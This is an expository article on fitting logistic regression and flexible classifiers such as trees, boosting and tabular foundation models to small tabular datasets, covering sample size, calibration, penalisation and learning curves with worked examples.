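# Logistic regression and flexible classifiers on small tabular datasets: accuracy, robustness and explainability

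## The prediction task, the data and the measures

Binary classification is the task of predicting which of two outcomes a case will have, such as whether a patient will die within a month or whether a borrower will default. The outcome to predict is called the event, and the event rate is the share of cases in which it happens. Many such problems use tabular data, a table with one row per case and one column per measured property, or feature, such as age or income. Another column records the outcomes of past cases. A learning method uses these past cases to produce a model, a rule that turns the features of a new case into a probability of the event.

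Logistic regression is the long-established method. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and treats the total as the log-odds of the event, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the event's probability. A risk of 10% means odds of 1 to 9 and log-odds of about −2.2. Anyone with the weights and the constant can redo the calculation by hand. Flexible learners can also fit curves, and interactions in which the effect of one feature depends on another, without anyone specifying them. Random forests and gradient boosting do this by combining many decision trees. Tabular foundation models, the newest kind, are neural networks trained in advance on a very large number of artificial tables, and they predict from a new table without refitting. Flexibility is useful because few relationships in medicine or lending are linear, but flexible learners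 need more data, and many of the tables in question have few rows.

### What counts as small

In an invented example, a table describes 200 patients admitted to one hospital with pneumonia. It has eight features: age, sex, heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, kidney function, diabetes, and whether the patient came from a care home. Of the 200 patients, 20 died within 30 days, an event rate of 10%.

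A model has only 20 deaths among the 200 rows from which to learn what separates those who die from those who survive. Another 200 survivors would add little information about who dies. *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2020) therefore puts the effective sample size for a yes-or-no outcome at roughly the number of events or non-events, whichever is smaller. Here that is 20, or 2.5 events per feature.

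An old rule of thumb is to have at least ten events per feature. The evidence for it is weak. Van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016) examined three earlier simulation studies in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, and only one supported the threshold. The total number of rows also turned out to matter. Riley and colleagues replace the rule with a set of calculations that depend on the event rate, the number of weights to estimate and how predictable the outcome is. One of these gives a minimum of 139 patients for estimating a 10% event rate to within five percentage points. The invented table meets that minimum but would very probably fail the stricter requirement, which limits how far the model overstates differences between patients. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, applied these calculations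 to simulated tables that also had eight features, and got minimum sizes between 323 and 1,845 patients.

Real tables are often too small as well. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 119 medical studies from July 2020 that built a logistic regression. The median study used 603 patients and 100 events, and the smallest used 37 patients. Of the 94 studies for which the reviewers could calculate a minimum size, 73% were below it. Datasets are smaller in some fields. In *Clinical Prediction Models for Contact X‐Ray Brachytherapy in Managing Rectal Cancers*, a review of rectal cancer models, the median was 229 patients and 57.5 events. A 2026 study of muscle loss after surgery, *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss*, closely resembles the invented table. It had eight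 candidate variables and a planned sample of ten patients, rather than ten events, per variable. The final sample was 115 patients, of whom 18 had the outcome, and the study presents its logistic model as exploratory.

### Overfitting, bias and variance

With so few events, a model may overfit, which means learning chance patterns that do not recur in new cases. Suppose that three of the 200 patients are diabetic, over 80 and from a care home, and that two of them died. A model that treats this combination separately would give the next such patient a 67% risk of death. Yet if the true risk is 15%, two or more deaths among three patients would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. Even if all eight features were yes-or-no, there would be 448 combinations of three traits, so a search through all of them would probably find a few such chance patterns.

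A model can also fail in the opposite way, by being too rigid to fit the true pattern. Statisticians call this kind of error bias. Suppose the true risk is high for patients with very low or very high blood pressure and low in between. A logistic regression with a single weight for blood pressure can only predict a risk that always rises or always falls as pressure increases, so it will misjudge patients at one end or the other however many rows it gets.

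A more flexible model can follow the bend, but it has to estimate the bend from the data. Suppose that 20 of the patients have very low blood pressure and that their true risk of death is 20%. On average, four of them would die, but in repeated samples the number would range from one to seven about 19 times in 20. A model that estimated the group's risk from these 20 patients alone would therefore usually put it between 5% and 35%, depending on which patients the hospital admitted. This change in the model from sample to sample is called variance.

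Reducing either bias or variance usually increases the other. Adding rows reduces variance but not bias, so the best degree of flexibility increases with the size of the table. In *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) state formally that a model typically approaches the true risks as the sample grows if its form can express them, but may never reach them otherwise. They also applied several sample-size methods to three worked cases. On average, the methods required five to ten times as many patients for flexible learners as for logistic regression. That ratio is rough, because the estimates for logistic regression alone ranged from 200 to 6,000 patients in the first case.

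Variance affects the choice of method as well as the predictions. *Hematological Versus Clinical Predictors of Tumor Grade in Endometrial Cancer*, a 2026 study, had between 17 and 59 events, depending on the analysis. When the researchers repeated the modelling, the scores were always close but the best-scoring algorithm changed from run to run, so reporting only one run would have made one algorithm look best.

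### Testing on new cases

An overfitted model performs very well on the rows it was trained on, so those rows cannot be used to test it. The simplest remedy is to divide the table into training data, which the method learns from, and test data, which is set aside until the end. Holding back a fifth of the invented table leaves 160 patients with 16 deaths for training and only four deaths for testing, too few for either purpose.

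Cross-validation makes better use of the rows. Researchers divide the 200 patients into five groups of 40, each with four deaths, and predict each group with a model trained on the other four. Each patient's prediction therefore comes from a model that was not trained on that patient, and the test covers all 20 deaths. Because the result depends somewhat on how the patients are divided, careful researchers repeat the procedure with new divisions. Any step that uses the outcomes, such as selecting the most promising features, has to happen inside each round, using only the training groups, or the held-out patients will influence the model. Bootstrapping, a related technique, refits the model on many samples drawn at random from the table, with repeats allowed, to estimate how much its apparent performance overstates its performance on new patients.

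Riley and colleagues recommend building the model on every row and using resampling to test it, rather than holding data back. But 45% of the studies reviewed by Dhiman and colleagues split their data, and these studies used on average only 69% of it to build the model.

### Ranking and probabilities

Five patients are enough to show how the common measures work.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Outcome | Squared error |
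|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | died | 0.3600 |
| B | 30% | survived | 0.0900 |
| C | 15% | died | 0.7225 |
| D | 10% | survived | 0.0100 |
| E | 5% | survived | 0.0025 |

The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one patient who died and one who survived, in which the patient who died had the higher predicted risk. Of the six pairs here, patient A ranks above all three survivors and patient C above two, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The percentage of correct classifications is a more familiar measure, but it is misleading when events are rare. In the invented table, a rule that predicts survival for everybody is right 90% of the time.

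AUC estimates from small datasets are imprecise. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, an AUC of 0.80 measured on 20 deaths and 180 survivors has a 95% interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.92. The same AUC measured on a held-out fifth of the data, with four deaths, has an interval from about 0.53 to the maximum of 1. Many published comparisons rank methods by AUC differences of 0.01 or 0.02.

The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave it unchanged, although every patient would then appear to be at very low risk (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*). The Brier score also depends on the size of the predictions. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, with death as 1 and survival as 0, and lower is better. Predicting the event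 rate for everyone gives a baseline score, which is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the five patients and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the invented table. The model has a good AUC for the five patients, but its Brier score of 0.237 is only slightly better than the baseline. Its predicted risks add up to one death, and two patients died. Even perfect probabilities do not bring the Brier score to zero, since a patient whose true risk is 20% contributes 0.16 on average.

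Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients given a risk of 20% have the event. Comparing total predicted and actual deaths is not enough to check calibration, because errors in different groups can cancel out. For example, a model that gives half of the 200 patients a risk of 5% and the other half 15% predicts 5 + 15 = 20 deaths, the same number as actually died. If eight of those deaths were in the low-risk half and 12 in the high-risk half, the predicted risk was three percentage points too low in the first and three too high in the second. The expected calibration error is the average size of these gaps over groups of patients, here 0.03. The integrated calibration index uses a smooth curve of observed risk instead of groups.

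The calibration slope is one of two further numbers that describe the direction of the error. It comes from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the predictions. A slope of 1 is right, a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too cautious. In the example, the predicted log-odds of the two halves differ by 1.21 and the actual log-odds by 0.45, so the slope is 0.45/1.21, or 0.37. Slopes below 1 are typical of overfitting. Ebrahim simulated tables with the same dimensions as the invented one, and even a logistic regression with a penalty, which pulls the weights towards zero to limit overfitting, had a median slope of only 0.72 to 0.75.

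The calibration intercept, fitted with the slope held at 1, shows whether predictions are too low or too high overall. Its target is 0, and a positive value means that they are too low. It is exactly 0 in the two-halves example. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, tested on 894 women. Its AUC of 0.91 and slope of 0.93 were good, but its intercept was 0.81. The actual odds of malignancy were therefore about 2.2 times the predicted odds, so a woman given a risk of 20% had an actual risk of about 36%.

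Small test sets also make these estimates imprecise. A 2026 study of diabetes in pregnancy, *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques*, reported a calibration slope of 0.56 from 160 women, 23 of whom developed the condition. The interval ran from 0.11 to 1.09, which includes both the ideal value of 1 and values so low that the spread of predicted risks would be nearly useless.

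A model that ranks cases well can still lead to poor decisions. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a test of two heart-disease models on two million British patients. Their AUCs were almost the same, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the Framingham model. At the usual treatment threshold, a ten-year risk of 20%, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment and the Framingham model 206, because the Framingham model overestimated risk.

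### Changed conditions and readable models

Cross-validation tests a model on patients from the same hospital and years as those it was trained on. It does not show whether the model's ranking and probabilities would stay accurate at a hospital with sicker patients or a different laboratory, or in later years. Researchers call such a difference between training and use a distribution shift, and they call a test on data from another place or period an external validation. Only 19 of the 119 studies that Dhiman and colleagues reviewed included an external validation.

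People who act on a prediction or are affected by it may also want to know how the model arrived at it. A doctor can work through a sum of eight weighted features on paper, but nobody can do that with several hundred trees. How much this difference matters, and whether an explanation produced afterwards can make up for it, are separate questions from accuracy. Explainability is also harder to measure than accuracy. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* that there is no consensus on how to compare methods on it.

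### Statistics or machine learning?

Much of the published evidence compares "machine learning" with "statistics", and researchers disagree about which category penalised logistic regression belongs to. Hu and colleagues base the distinction on how the features and settings are chosen. In statistical logistic regression, the researcher fixes them beforehand from knowledge of the subject. In the machine-learning version, cross-validation sets the strength of the penalty and an algorithm may select the features. Hu and colleagues concede, however, that even penalised logistic regression does not find curved relationships or interactions by itself.

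Whether penalised logistic regression is labelled machine learning or statistics can reverse a study's result. Suppose that a study finds an AUC of 0.74 for plain logistic regression, 0.78 for penalised logistic regression and 0.76 for a random forest. The best machine learning model is ahead by 0.04 if the penalised model counts as machine learning, but behind by 0.02 if it counts as statistics. A review that pools many such studies by their labels will mix the two classifications. To judge whether flexibility helps on small tables, it is more useful to group methods by what they can fit. Both kinds of logistic regression then belong together, because a penalty changes the size of the weights but the model is still a weighted sum.

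## How logistic regression learns from few rows

A logistic regression for the invented pneumonia table has nine numbers to learn: a constant and one weight for each of the eight features. In symbols, the model is

log(p/(1−p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₈x₈

where p is the probability of death, a the constant, each x a feature and each b its weight. One more step turns the total into a probability: p = 1/(1 + e^(−total)).

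Suppose the constant is −2.9, the log-odds of death for a 70-year-old woman with no diabetes who lives in her own home. Her heart rate is 90, her systolic blood pressure 120, her temperature 38 °C and her blood urea, a measure of kidney function, 7 mmol/L. Her risk of death is 1/(1 + e^2.9), or about 5%. A sicker man of 80 differs from her as follows.

| Feature | Difference from the woman | Weight | Product |
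|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 10 years older | 0.05 per year | 0.50 |
| Sex | male | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Heart rate | 20 beats faster | 0.01 per beat | 0.20 |
| Blood pressure | 20 mmHg lower | −0.02 per mmHg | 0.40 |
| Temperature | 0.5 °C higher | −0.20 per degree | −0.10 |
| Blood urea | 5 mmol/L higher | 0.08 per mmol/L | 0.40 |
| Diabetes | yes | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Care home | no difference | 0.60 | 0 |

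The products add up to 1.9, so the man's log-odds are −2.9 + 1.9 = −1.0 and his risk is 1/(1 + e^1.0), or 27%.

The sum rests on two strong assumptions. Every effect is a straight line on the log-odds scale, so an extra year of age adds 0.05 whether the patient is 30 or 80. There are also no interactions unless the researcher adds them, so diabetes adds 0.30 at any age. The same weight can change the probability by different amounts. Living in a care home would raise the woman's risk from 5% to 9% and the man's from 27% to 40%.

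The standard way to find the weights is maximum likelihood, which selects the values that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. Each patient contributes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. The man in the example would contribute ln 0.27 = −1.31 if he died and ln 0.73 = −0.31 if he survived. The sum over all patients is the log-likelihood:

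ℓ = Σ [y ln p + (1−y) ln(1−p)], where y is 1 for a death and 0 for a survival

With no features, the model that best fits 20 deaths among 200 patients gives everyone a risk of 10%, for a log-likelihood of −65.0. A risk of 5% for everyone gives −69.1, and 20% gives −72.4. With features, an algorithm adjusts the constant and the weights in steps until the log-likelihood stops rising. If the eight features raise it to −50.3, twice the gain is 29.4. This is the likelihood-ratio statistic, which is used below to estimate how much of the gain is overfitting.

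### Weights that are too large

On small tables, maximum likelihood gives weights that are on average too far from zero, even if the straight-line assumption is true. Part of the reason is the log-odds scale. If a group's true risk of death is 20%, its log-odds are −1.39. A sample in which 10% die gives −2.20, and one in which 30% die gives −0.85. Both samples are off by 10 percentage points, but their log-odds average −1.52, which is further from zero than the true value.

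Van Smeden and colleagues measured this bias in simulations with two features. At six to ten events per feature, the estimated weight exceeded the true one by 8% on average and by 31% in the worst setting. At 20 to 30 events per feature, the average excess was 3%. The bias was larger for strong effects, and in a single-feature simulation a small bias remained at 150 events.

Chance adds a further distortion. A feature unrelated to death will still differ a little between the 20 patients who died and the 180 who survived, and maximum likelihood fits a weight to that difference. Both distortions make the predictions too extreme.

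In the extreme case, which statisticians call separation, the best-fitting weight is infinite. Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues show this in *To tune or not to tune* (2021) with two tables of 100 patients and a single yes-or-no feature. In table A, nine of the 80 patients with the feature had the event, and none of the 20 without it did. Maximum likelihood therefore pushes the predicted risk for those 20 towards zero. Together they contribute −0.20 to the log-likelihood at a predicted risk of 1% and −0.02 at 0.1%, so a larger weight always improves the fit.

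The statisticians Albert and Anderson worked out exactly when logistic regression has finite weights, a result that *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* restates. Finite weights exist only if no weighted sum of the features puts the events on one side of a cut-off and the non-events on the other. The split still counts if events and non-events both lie exactly on the cut-off, as in table A. When such a split exists, which is called separation, fitting software often stops at some large weight that differs between programs. Separation becomes more likely with fewer rows and more features. In simulations by Šinkovec and colleagues, it occurred in up to 85% of tables with 100 rows, five strong features and an event rate of 10%.

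### Penalties and Firth's correction

A penalty makes large weights costly. Ridge regression maximises the log-likelihood minus a multiple of the squared weights:

ℓ − (λ/2) Σ b²

λ sets the strength of the penalty. Raising a weight from 1 to 2 adds 1.5λ to the penalty and raising it from 2 to 3 adds 2.5λ, so a weight grows only while the improvement in fit exceeds the added penalty. Under separation, the improvement shrinks towards zero as the weight grows, so the weight stays finite. Researchers usually rescale the features to a common spread first, since otherwise the penalty would depend on whether age is in years or decades. The constant has no penalty, which keeps the average predicted risk equal to the event rate.

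The lasso replaces the squares with absolute values, ℓ − λ Σ |b|. The penalty then grows by λ per unit increase in a weight's size, even at zero. If moving a feature's weight away from zero improves the fit ℓ at a lower rate than that, the weight stays at exactly zero and the feature drops out of the model. The ridge penalty is flat at zero, so ridge shrinks weights but almost never makes them exactly zero. The lasso's shorter model is convenient, but selecting features reliably takes data. Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues (2020), in *Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance*, cite a suggestion that it may take 50 events per feature.

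Uniform shrinkage is a cruder remedy. It fits the model without a penalty, multiplies every weight by the same factor between 0 and 1, and then re-estimates the constant. This doesn't change how the model ranks patients by predicted risk, so it cannot change the AUC.

Firth's correction has no λ to choose. It maximises

ℓ + ½ ln |I|

where |I| is the determinant of the information matrix, a measure of how precisely the data fix the weights. Each patient adds to this matrix in proportion to p(1−p), which is largest at a predicted risk of 50% and falls to zero as the risk approaches 0 or 1. Under separation, growing weights push the predictions towards those extremes, so the determinant shrinks, its logarithm falls without limit and the weights stay finite. In the simulations of van Smeden and colleagues, the average excess at six to ten events per feature fell from 8% to 0.4%.

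With a single yes-or-no feature, Firth's correction amounts to adding half an event and half a non-event to each group. In table A, the risk is then 0.5/21 = 2.4% in the group without the feature and 9.5/81 = 11.7% in the group with it. The feature's weight is the difference between the two groups' log-odds, 1.70. The average predicted risk is 9.9%, although only 9% of the patients had the event. Firth's correction generally pulls the average predicted risk towards one half, which matters when events are rare.

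Firth's logistic regression with intercept correction, or FLIC, corrects this. According to *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization*, it keeps Firth's weights, treats each patient's total as fixed and refits only the constant by maximum likelihood. In table A, the constant falls by about 0.10, the predicted risks become 2.2% and 10.7%, and their average returns to 9%.

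### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Ridge and the lasso work only as well as the choice of λ. Analysts usually choose it by cross-validation, trying a range of values and keeping the one that best predicts the held-out cases. Table B of Šinkovec and colleagues shows why this is unreliable on a small table. It is the same as table A except that one of the 20 patients without the feature had the event. Both tables come from the same random process, with a true weight of 1 and true risks of 4.5% without the feature and 11.4% with it.

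The researchers held out each patient in turn and tried 200 values of λ from 0.000001 to 100. In table A, the unpenalized model correctly predicts a risk of zero for each of the 20 held-out patients without the feature. Any penalty makes those predictions worse, so cross-validation selects the smallest λ. In table B, holding out the one patient who had the event leaves 19 patients who did not, so the unpenalized model predicts a risk of zero for that patient. Only a heavy penalty reduces this very large error, so cross-validation selects the largest λ.

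| Method | Weight, table A | Risk without the feature, A | Weight, table B | Risk without the feature, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 1.00 | 4.5% | 1.00 | 4.5% |
| Maximum likelihood | infinite | 0% | 0.88 | 5% |
| Ridge, λ by cross-validation | 13.94 | 0% | 0.06 | 10% |
| Ridge, λ fixed in advance | 1.54 | 3% | 0.65 | 6% |
| FLIC | 1.70 | 2% | 0.55 | 7% |

One patient's outcome moved the penalty from one end of the range to the other. Across 500 generated tables of this kind, cross-validation picked the smallest penalty value in 42% and the largest in 38%.

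The problem extends beyond the extreme case of a single feature. Van Calster and colleagues simulated 60 settings with three to 50 events per feature, built models on 1,000 tables in each and tested every model on a million new cases. Penalties and shrinkage brought the calibration slope closer to 1 on average, but often made it vary more from table to table than plain maximum likelihood did. The amount of shrinkage a method applied was usually negatively correlated with the amount the table needed. Firth's correction was the exception, shrinking the weights only a little but consistently.

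The negative correlation arises because cross-validation tests the model on patients from the same table. If the 20 patients who died happen to be unusually old, age will look like a stronger predictor than it is. The held-out patients show the same exaggeration, so a large weight for age predicts them well too, and cross-validation selects too weak a penalty. *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2021) also found that ridge, the lasso and uniform shrinkage were least dependable on small samples.

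Shrinkage can even harm a model that was already well calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues describe an ovarian cancer model with 191 malignancies and 52 candidate weights. On 312 patients held back for testing, its calibration slope was 1.09, so its predictions were if anything slightly cautious. Uniform shrinkage would have multiplied the weights by 0.89 and moved the slope to 1.22. The test set was small, so the slope of 1.09 may be partly due to chance.

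An alternative is to fix λ before looking at the data. Šinkovec and colleagues used λ = 2, which is equivalent to assuming that 95% of weights lie between −1.4 and 1.4 per standard deviation of the feature. In their larger simulations, this gave far more stable weights than cross-validation did. The fixed penalty also gave the best predicted probabilities when the features had strong effects and none was irrelevant, but cross-validated ridge was usually best when a table of 100 rows included five irrelevant features. The AUC hardly differed between methods. Tuning is therefore mostly a problem for estimating probabilities and interpreting the weights, and much less for ranking.

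Published comparisons of methods still tend to use logistic regression tuned this way. For *PMLBmini*, a benchmark of 44 datasets with at most 500 rows, Knauer, Grimm and Rodner (2024) chose λ from four values by three-fold cross-validation, though they warned that such tuning can reduce performance on individual small datasets.

### How many rows are enough

Under the old rule of ten events per feature, the invented table would need 80 deaths, or 800 patients. Riley and colleagues point out that the 1990s simulations behind the rule focused more on the accuracy of the weights than on that of the predicted risks, and that other researchers have proposed anything from fewer than ten events per feature to 50. Van Smeden and colleagues re-examined three simulation studies, two of which did not support the rule. One suggested the rule was too strict, with severe problems mainly between two and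 four events per feature, and the other suggested it was too lenient, with substantial problems even above ten. Much of the disagreement arose because the studies used different methods to detect and discard separated tables, a few of which can dominate an average.

Riley's replacement starts from the likelihood-ratio statistic, LR, which was 29.4 in the invented table. Eight features of pure noise would still raise LR by about eight on average. The statisticians Van Houwelingen and Le Cessie therefore estimated the share of the fit that is real as

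S = 1 − P/LR

where P is the number of weights, not counting the constant. Here S is 1 − 8/29.4, or 0.73.

To plan a study, a researcher needs S before there is any data, so the formula uses an anticipated strength of prediction instead of LR. The measure is the Cox–Snell R², which is 1 − e^(−LR/n) for n rows. The invented table has an apparent R² of 0.137, and multiplying by S gives the 0.10 that would probably hold up in new patients. Writing LR in terms of n and R²/S and rearranging gives the formula, which Pate, Martin and Riley (2026) set out in *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression*:

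n = P / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

The usual target is S = 0.9. With P = 8 and R² = 0.10, the logarithm is ln(1 − 0.111) = −0.1178. Multiplying by S − 1 = −0.1 gives 0.01178, and 8/0.01178 is 679.2, so the study needs 680 patients. The maximum R² at a 10% event rate is only 0.48, so a value of 0.10 is not as poor as it sounds.

With 200 rows, solving the same equation for S gives 0.73 again. On average over many tables of this size, the differences in log-odds between patients should therefore be 0.73 times as large as the model predicts. For a patient whose total is 2 above the average of −2.2, the model gives a log-odds of −0.2, a risk of 45%, but the better estimate is −2.2 + 0.73 × 2 = −0.74, a risk of 32%. For a patient 2 below the average, the risk should be 2.5% instead of 1.5%. The expected calibration slope is also about 0.73, close to the values that Ebrahim measured at this size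 with FLIC.

The answer depends heavily on R², which the researcher has to guess from earlier studies.

| Anticipated R² | Rows needed | Deaths | Deaths per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,400 | 140 | 17.5 |
| 0.10 | 680 | 68 | 8.5 |
| 0.20 | 319 | 32 | 4.0 |

No single number of events per feature could suit all three cases. Strong predictors need fewer rows because they are easier to distinguish from noise.

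The formula can recommend too few rows or too many. Pate and colleagues simulated about 12,000 settings and built models on tables of exactly the recommended size, which should give an average slope of 0.9. The typical average was only 0.84 when the true AUC was between 0.80 and 0.85, and 0.94 when it was between 0.60 and 0.65. Finding the required size by simulation instead kept the average close to 0.9 throughout. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*, also found large shortfalls at an AUC of 0.90. They suspect that near-separation is the cause, because extreme predicted risks were common in those tables even though the fitting algorithm had apparently finished normally.

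A calibration slope that is correct on average does not guarantee a good model from a single dataset. In the simulations of *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations*, the middle half of the slopes typically spanned about 0.12 even at the recommended sample size. Penalties reduced overfitting further on average but made the slopes vary slightly more.

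### Adding curves and interactions

A researcher who doubts the straight-line assumption can loosen it within logistic regression, most simply by adding a column to the table. For example, if d is the difference in blood pressure from 130, in tens of mmHg, then the terms −0.1d + 0.08d² add 0 to the weighted sum at 130, 1.68 at 90 and 0.88 at 170, so the risk rises at both ends. A spline is more flexible and joins several short curves smoothly. To model an interaction between age and diabetes, the researcher adds the product of the two as a column, and its weight is the extra effect of each year of age in diabetic patients. The model is still a weighted sum, and maximum likelihood fits it as before.

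Each addition needs at least one more weight, and the sample-size rules count weights, not features. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* describes a model of blood clots in patients with a heart muscle disease. It had 13 features but 15 weights, because a three-category severity scale needs two weights and heart wall thickness appeared both unchanged and squared. With 75 events among 2,082 patients, the model had five events per weight.

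In the invented table, at an R² of 0.10, each extra weight raises the requirement by about 85 patients. Using splines with three weights for each of the five continuous features would bring the total to 18 weights, which would require 1,529 patients. Adding all 28 pairwise interactions to the original eight weights would require 3,057. With 200 rows, the 18-weight model would have an expected S of 0.55, compared with 0.73 for the eight-weight model.

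Adding a curve that captures a real pattern can require few extra patients. If a three-weight spline for blood pressure raised the R² from 0.10 to 0.12, the model would have ten weights and need 699 patients, only 19 more than with straight lines. Researchers should choose such terms from medical knowledge before seeing the outcomes. Riley and colleagues stress that every weight considered counts towards overfitting, including those dropped from the final model, so trying 28 interactions and keeping the best one counts as much as keeping them all.

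Ebrahim tested a generalised additive model, which fits a smooth curve for each continuous feature. At 200 rows, the model had the largest calibration error of the methods he compared. Its predicted risks were 4.3 to 5.3 percentage points from the truth on average, against 1.8 to 4.0 for FLIC. This held even in the simulations where the true effects were curved and the additive model had the right form. At 200 rows, the variance from estimating the curves outweighed the bias from leaving them out.

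## How trees, boosting and pretrained models learn from few rows

A logistic regression can fit a curve only if the researcher adds columns for it. Tree-based methods fit curves and interactions automatically, but they need more events to do so reliably. Tabular foundation models reduce that need by using a neural network pretrained on millions of other tables.

### Decision trees

A decision tree sorts patients into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient is over 75. The predicted risk for everyone in a final group is the share of that group who died. To build the tree, an algorithm tries every cut-off of every feature, keeps the split that best separates deaths from survivals, and repeats the search within both new groups.

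One measure of separation is the log-likelihood, which logistic regression also maximises. In the invented pneumonia table, a risk of 10% for everyone gives −65.0. If 14 of the 80 patients over 75 died but only six of the 120 younger ones, risks of 17.5% and 5% for the two groups give −60.9. The algorithm has up to 998 possible first splits to compare, because each of the five continuous features allows up to 199 cut-offs and each of the three yes-or-no features allows one.

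Following one branch of the tree shows how quickly the deaths run out.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Over 75 | 80 | 14 | 17.5% |
| Over 75, blood pressure below 100 | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Over 75, blood pressure below 100, urea above 11 | 8 | 5 | 62.5% |

The third split is based on only 20 patients and seven deaths. Even if urea were unrelated to death in this group, eight patients picked at random would include at least five of the seven deaths about 5% of the time. The algorithm chooses the best of up to 98 splits at this point, so it can easily find one that looks this good by chance.

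In a logistic regression, all 200 patients contribute to every weight. The 13 deaths outside the group of 20 also help estimate the effect of urea, because the model assumes that urea has the same effect in everyone. A tree doesn't assume this, so it can represent real interactions, such as low blood pressure being dangerous only in old patients, but it has to estimate each effect again in every branch.

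Trees are also poor at modelling gradual effects. A tree that stopped after the first split would give a 74-year-old a risk of 5% and a 76-year-old a risk of 17.5%. A tree needs several splits to follow a steady rise in risk with age, and each split divides the deaths among more groups.

### Forests and boosting

Replacing a few patients in the training data can change the first split of a tree and therefore everything below it. A random forest reduces this instability by averaging the predictions of several hundred trees. Each tree learns from its own bootstrap sample of 200 rows, which contains on average about 127 different patients, including about 13 of the 20 who died.

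How much the averaging helps depends on how similar the trees are. If one tree's prediction for a patient has variance σ², and the predictions of any two trees have correlation ρ, the average of B trees has variance

ρσ² + (1−ρ)σ²/B

Suppose a single tree's prediction typically varies by 15 percentage points from one training sample to another. If the correlation between trees' predictions is 0.5, the average of 500 trees still varies by 10.6 points, and adding more trees barely changes that. If the correlation is 0.2, the average varies by 6.7 points. A random forest lowers the correlation by letting each split consider only a few randomly chosen features. Bagging, an older method, also averages trees but considers every feature at every split.

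Boosting sums the outputs of small trees instead of averaging those of large ones. It starts every patient at the log-odds of the event rate, −2.2, which is a risk of 10%. Each patient's error is the outcome minus the predicted risk p, which is 0.9 for a patient who died and −0.1 for one who survived. The first tree fits these errors. If it splits at age 75, the errors add up to 6.0 among the 80 older patients and −6.0 among the 120 younger ones. Dividing each total by the group's sum of p(1−p) gives a change in log-odds of 0.83 for the older patients and −0.56 for the younger.

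The algorithm applies only a fraction of this change, often a tenth. The older patients' predicted risk rises from 10% to 10.8%, and the younger patients' falls to 9.5%. The next tree fits the remaining errors, and this repeats for perhaps several hundred trees. Small steps and early stopping limit overfitting much as a penalty does in logistic regression.

Boosting fits each new tree to the whole table, or to a large random part of it, so its splits are not left with as few deaths as the lower splits of a single deep tree. If every tree has only one split, the final model adds up one step-shaped curve per feature on the log-odds scale, which makes it closer to a logistic regression than to a large tree. Deeper trees add interactions. The analyst has to choose the depth, step size and number of trees, usually by cross-validation, which is as unreliable here on a small table as it is for choosing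 λ.

### Why learning curves cross

A learning curve shows how a method's error changes as the training table grows. Logistic regression has few weights to estimate, so its error falls quickly, then levels off at the bias of its linear form. A flexible learner starts with a larger error because its variance is high, but its error keeps falling for longer. If the true risks contain nonlinear effects or interactions, the two learning curves eventually cross.

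In 2003, Perlich, Provost and Simonoff compared logistic regression with decision trees and found that logistic regression was generally better on smaller training sets and trees on larger ones. The better method on a given problem often changed as the training set grew, so a comparison at a single size can mislead.

Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg suggested in 2014 that flexible methods may need more than ten times as many events per feature as logistic regression to rank patients adequately. Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues cited this figure and ran their own large simulations in *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques* (2025).

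The researchers began with UK records of 217,216 patients admitted with an acute coronary syndrome, meaning a heart attack or a closely related emergency. The records had ten features, and 6.3% of the patients died in hospital. They fitted a model to all the records and treated its predictions as the patients' true risks. They then drew new outcomes at random from those risks, trained each method on a sample, and measured how far its predictions were from the true risks in the remaining patients. They did this 1,000 times for each setting.

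The sample sizes came from another of Riley's formulas, which estimates how many rows a logistic regression needs for a chosen average error in its predicted risks. For an error of two percentage points, the formula gives 1,182 rows here and would give about 1,200 for the invented table, six times as many as that table has.

In one setting, the true risks came from a model that matched none of the methods. It had 320 parameters and included interactions between all pairs of features. The table shows the median error in percentage points.

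| Rows | Deaths, about | Logistic regression | Boosting | Random forest | Bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,182 | 75 | 2.83 | 3.06 | 3.47 | 4.77 |
| 2,005 | 126 | 2.63 | 2.79 | 3.30 | 4.57 |
| 4,225 | 266 | 2.46 | 2.46 | 3.14 | 4.33 |
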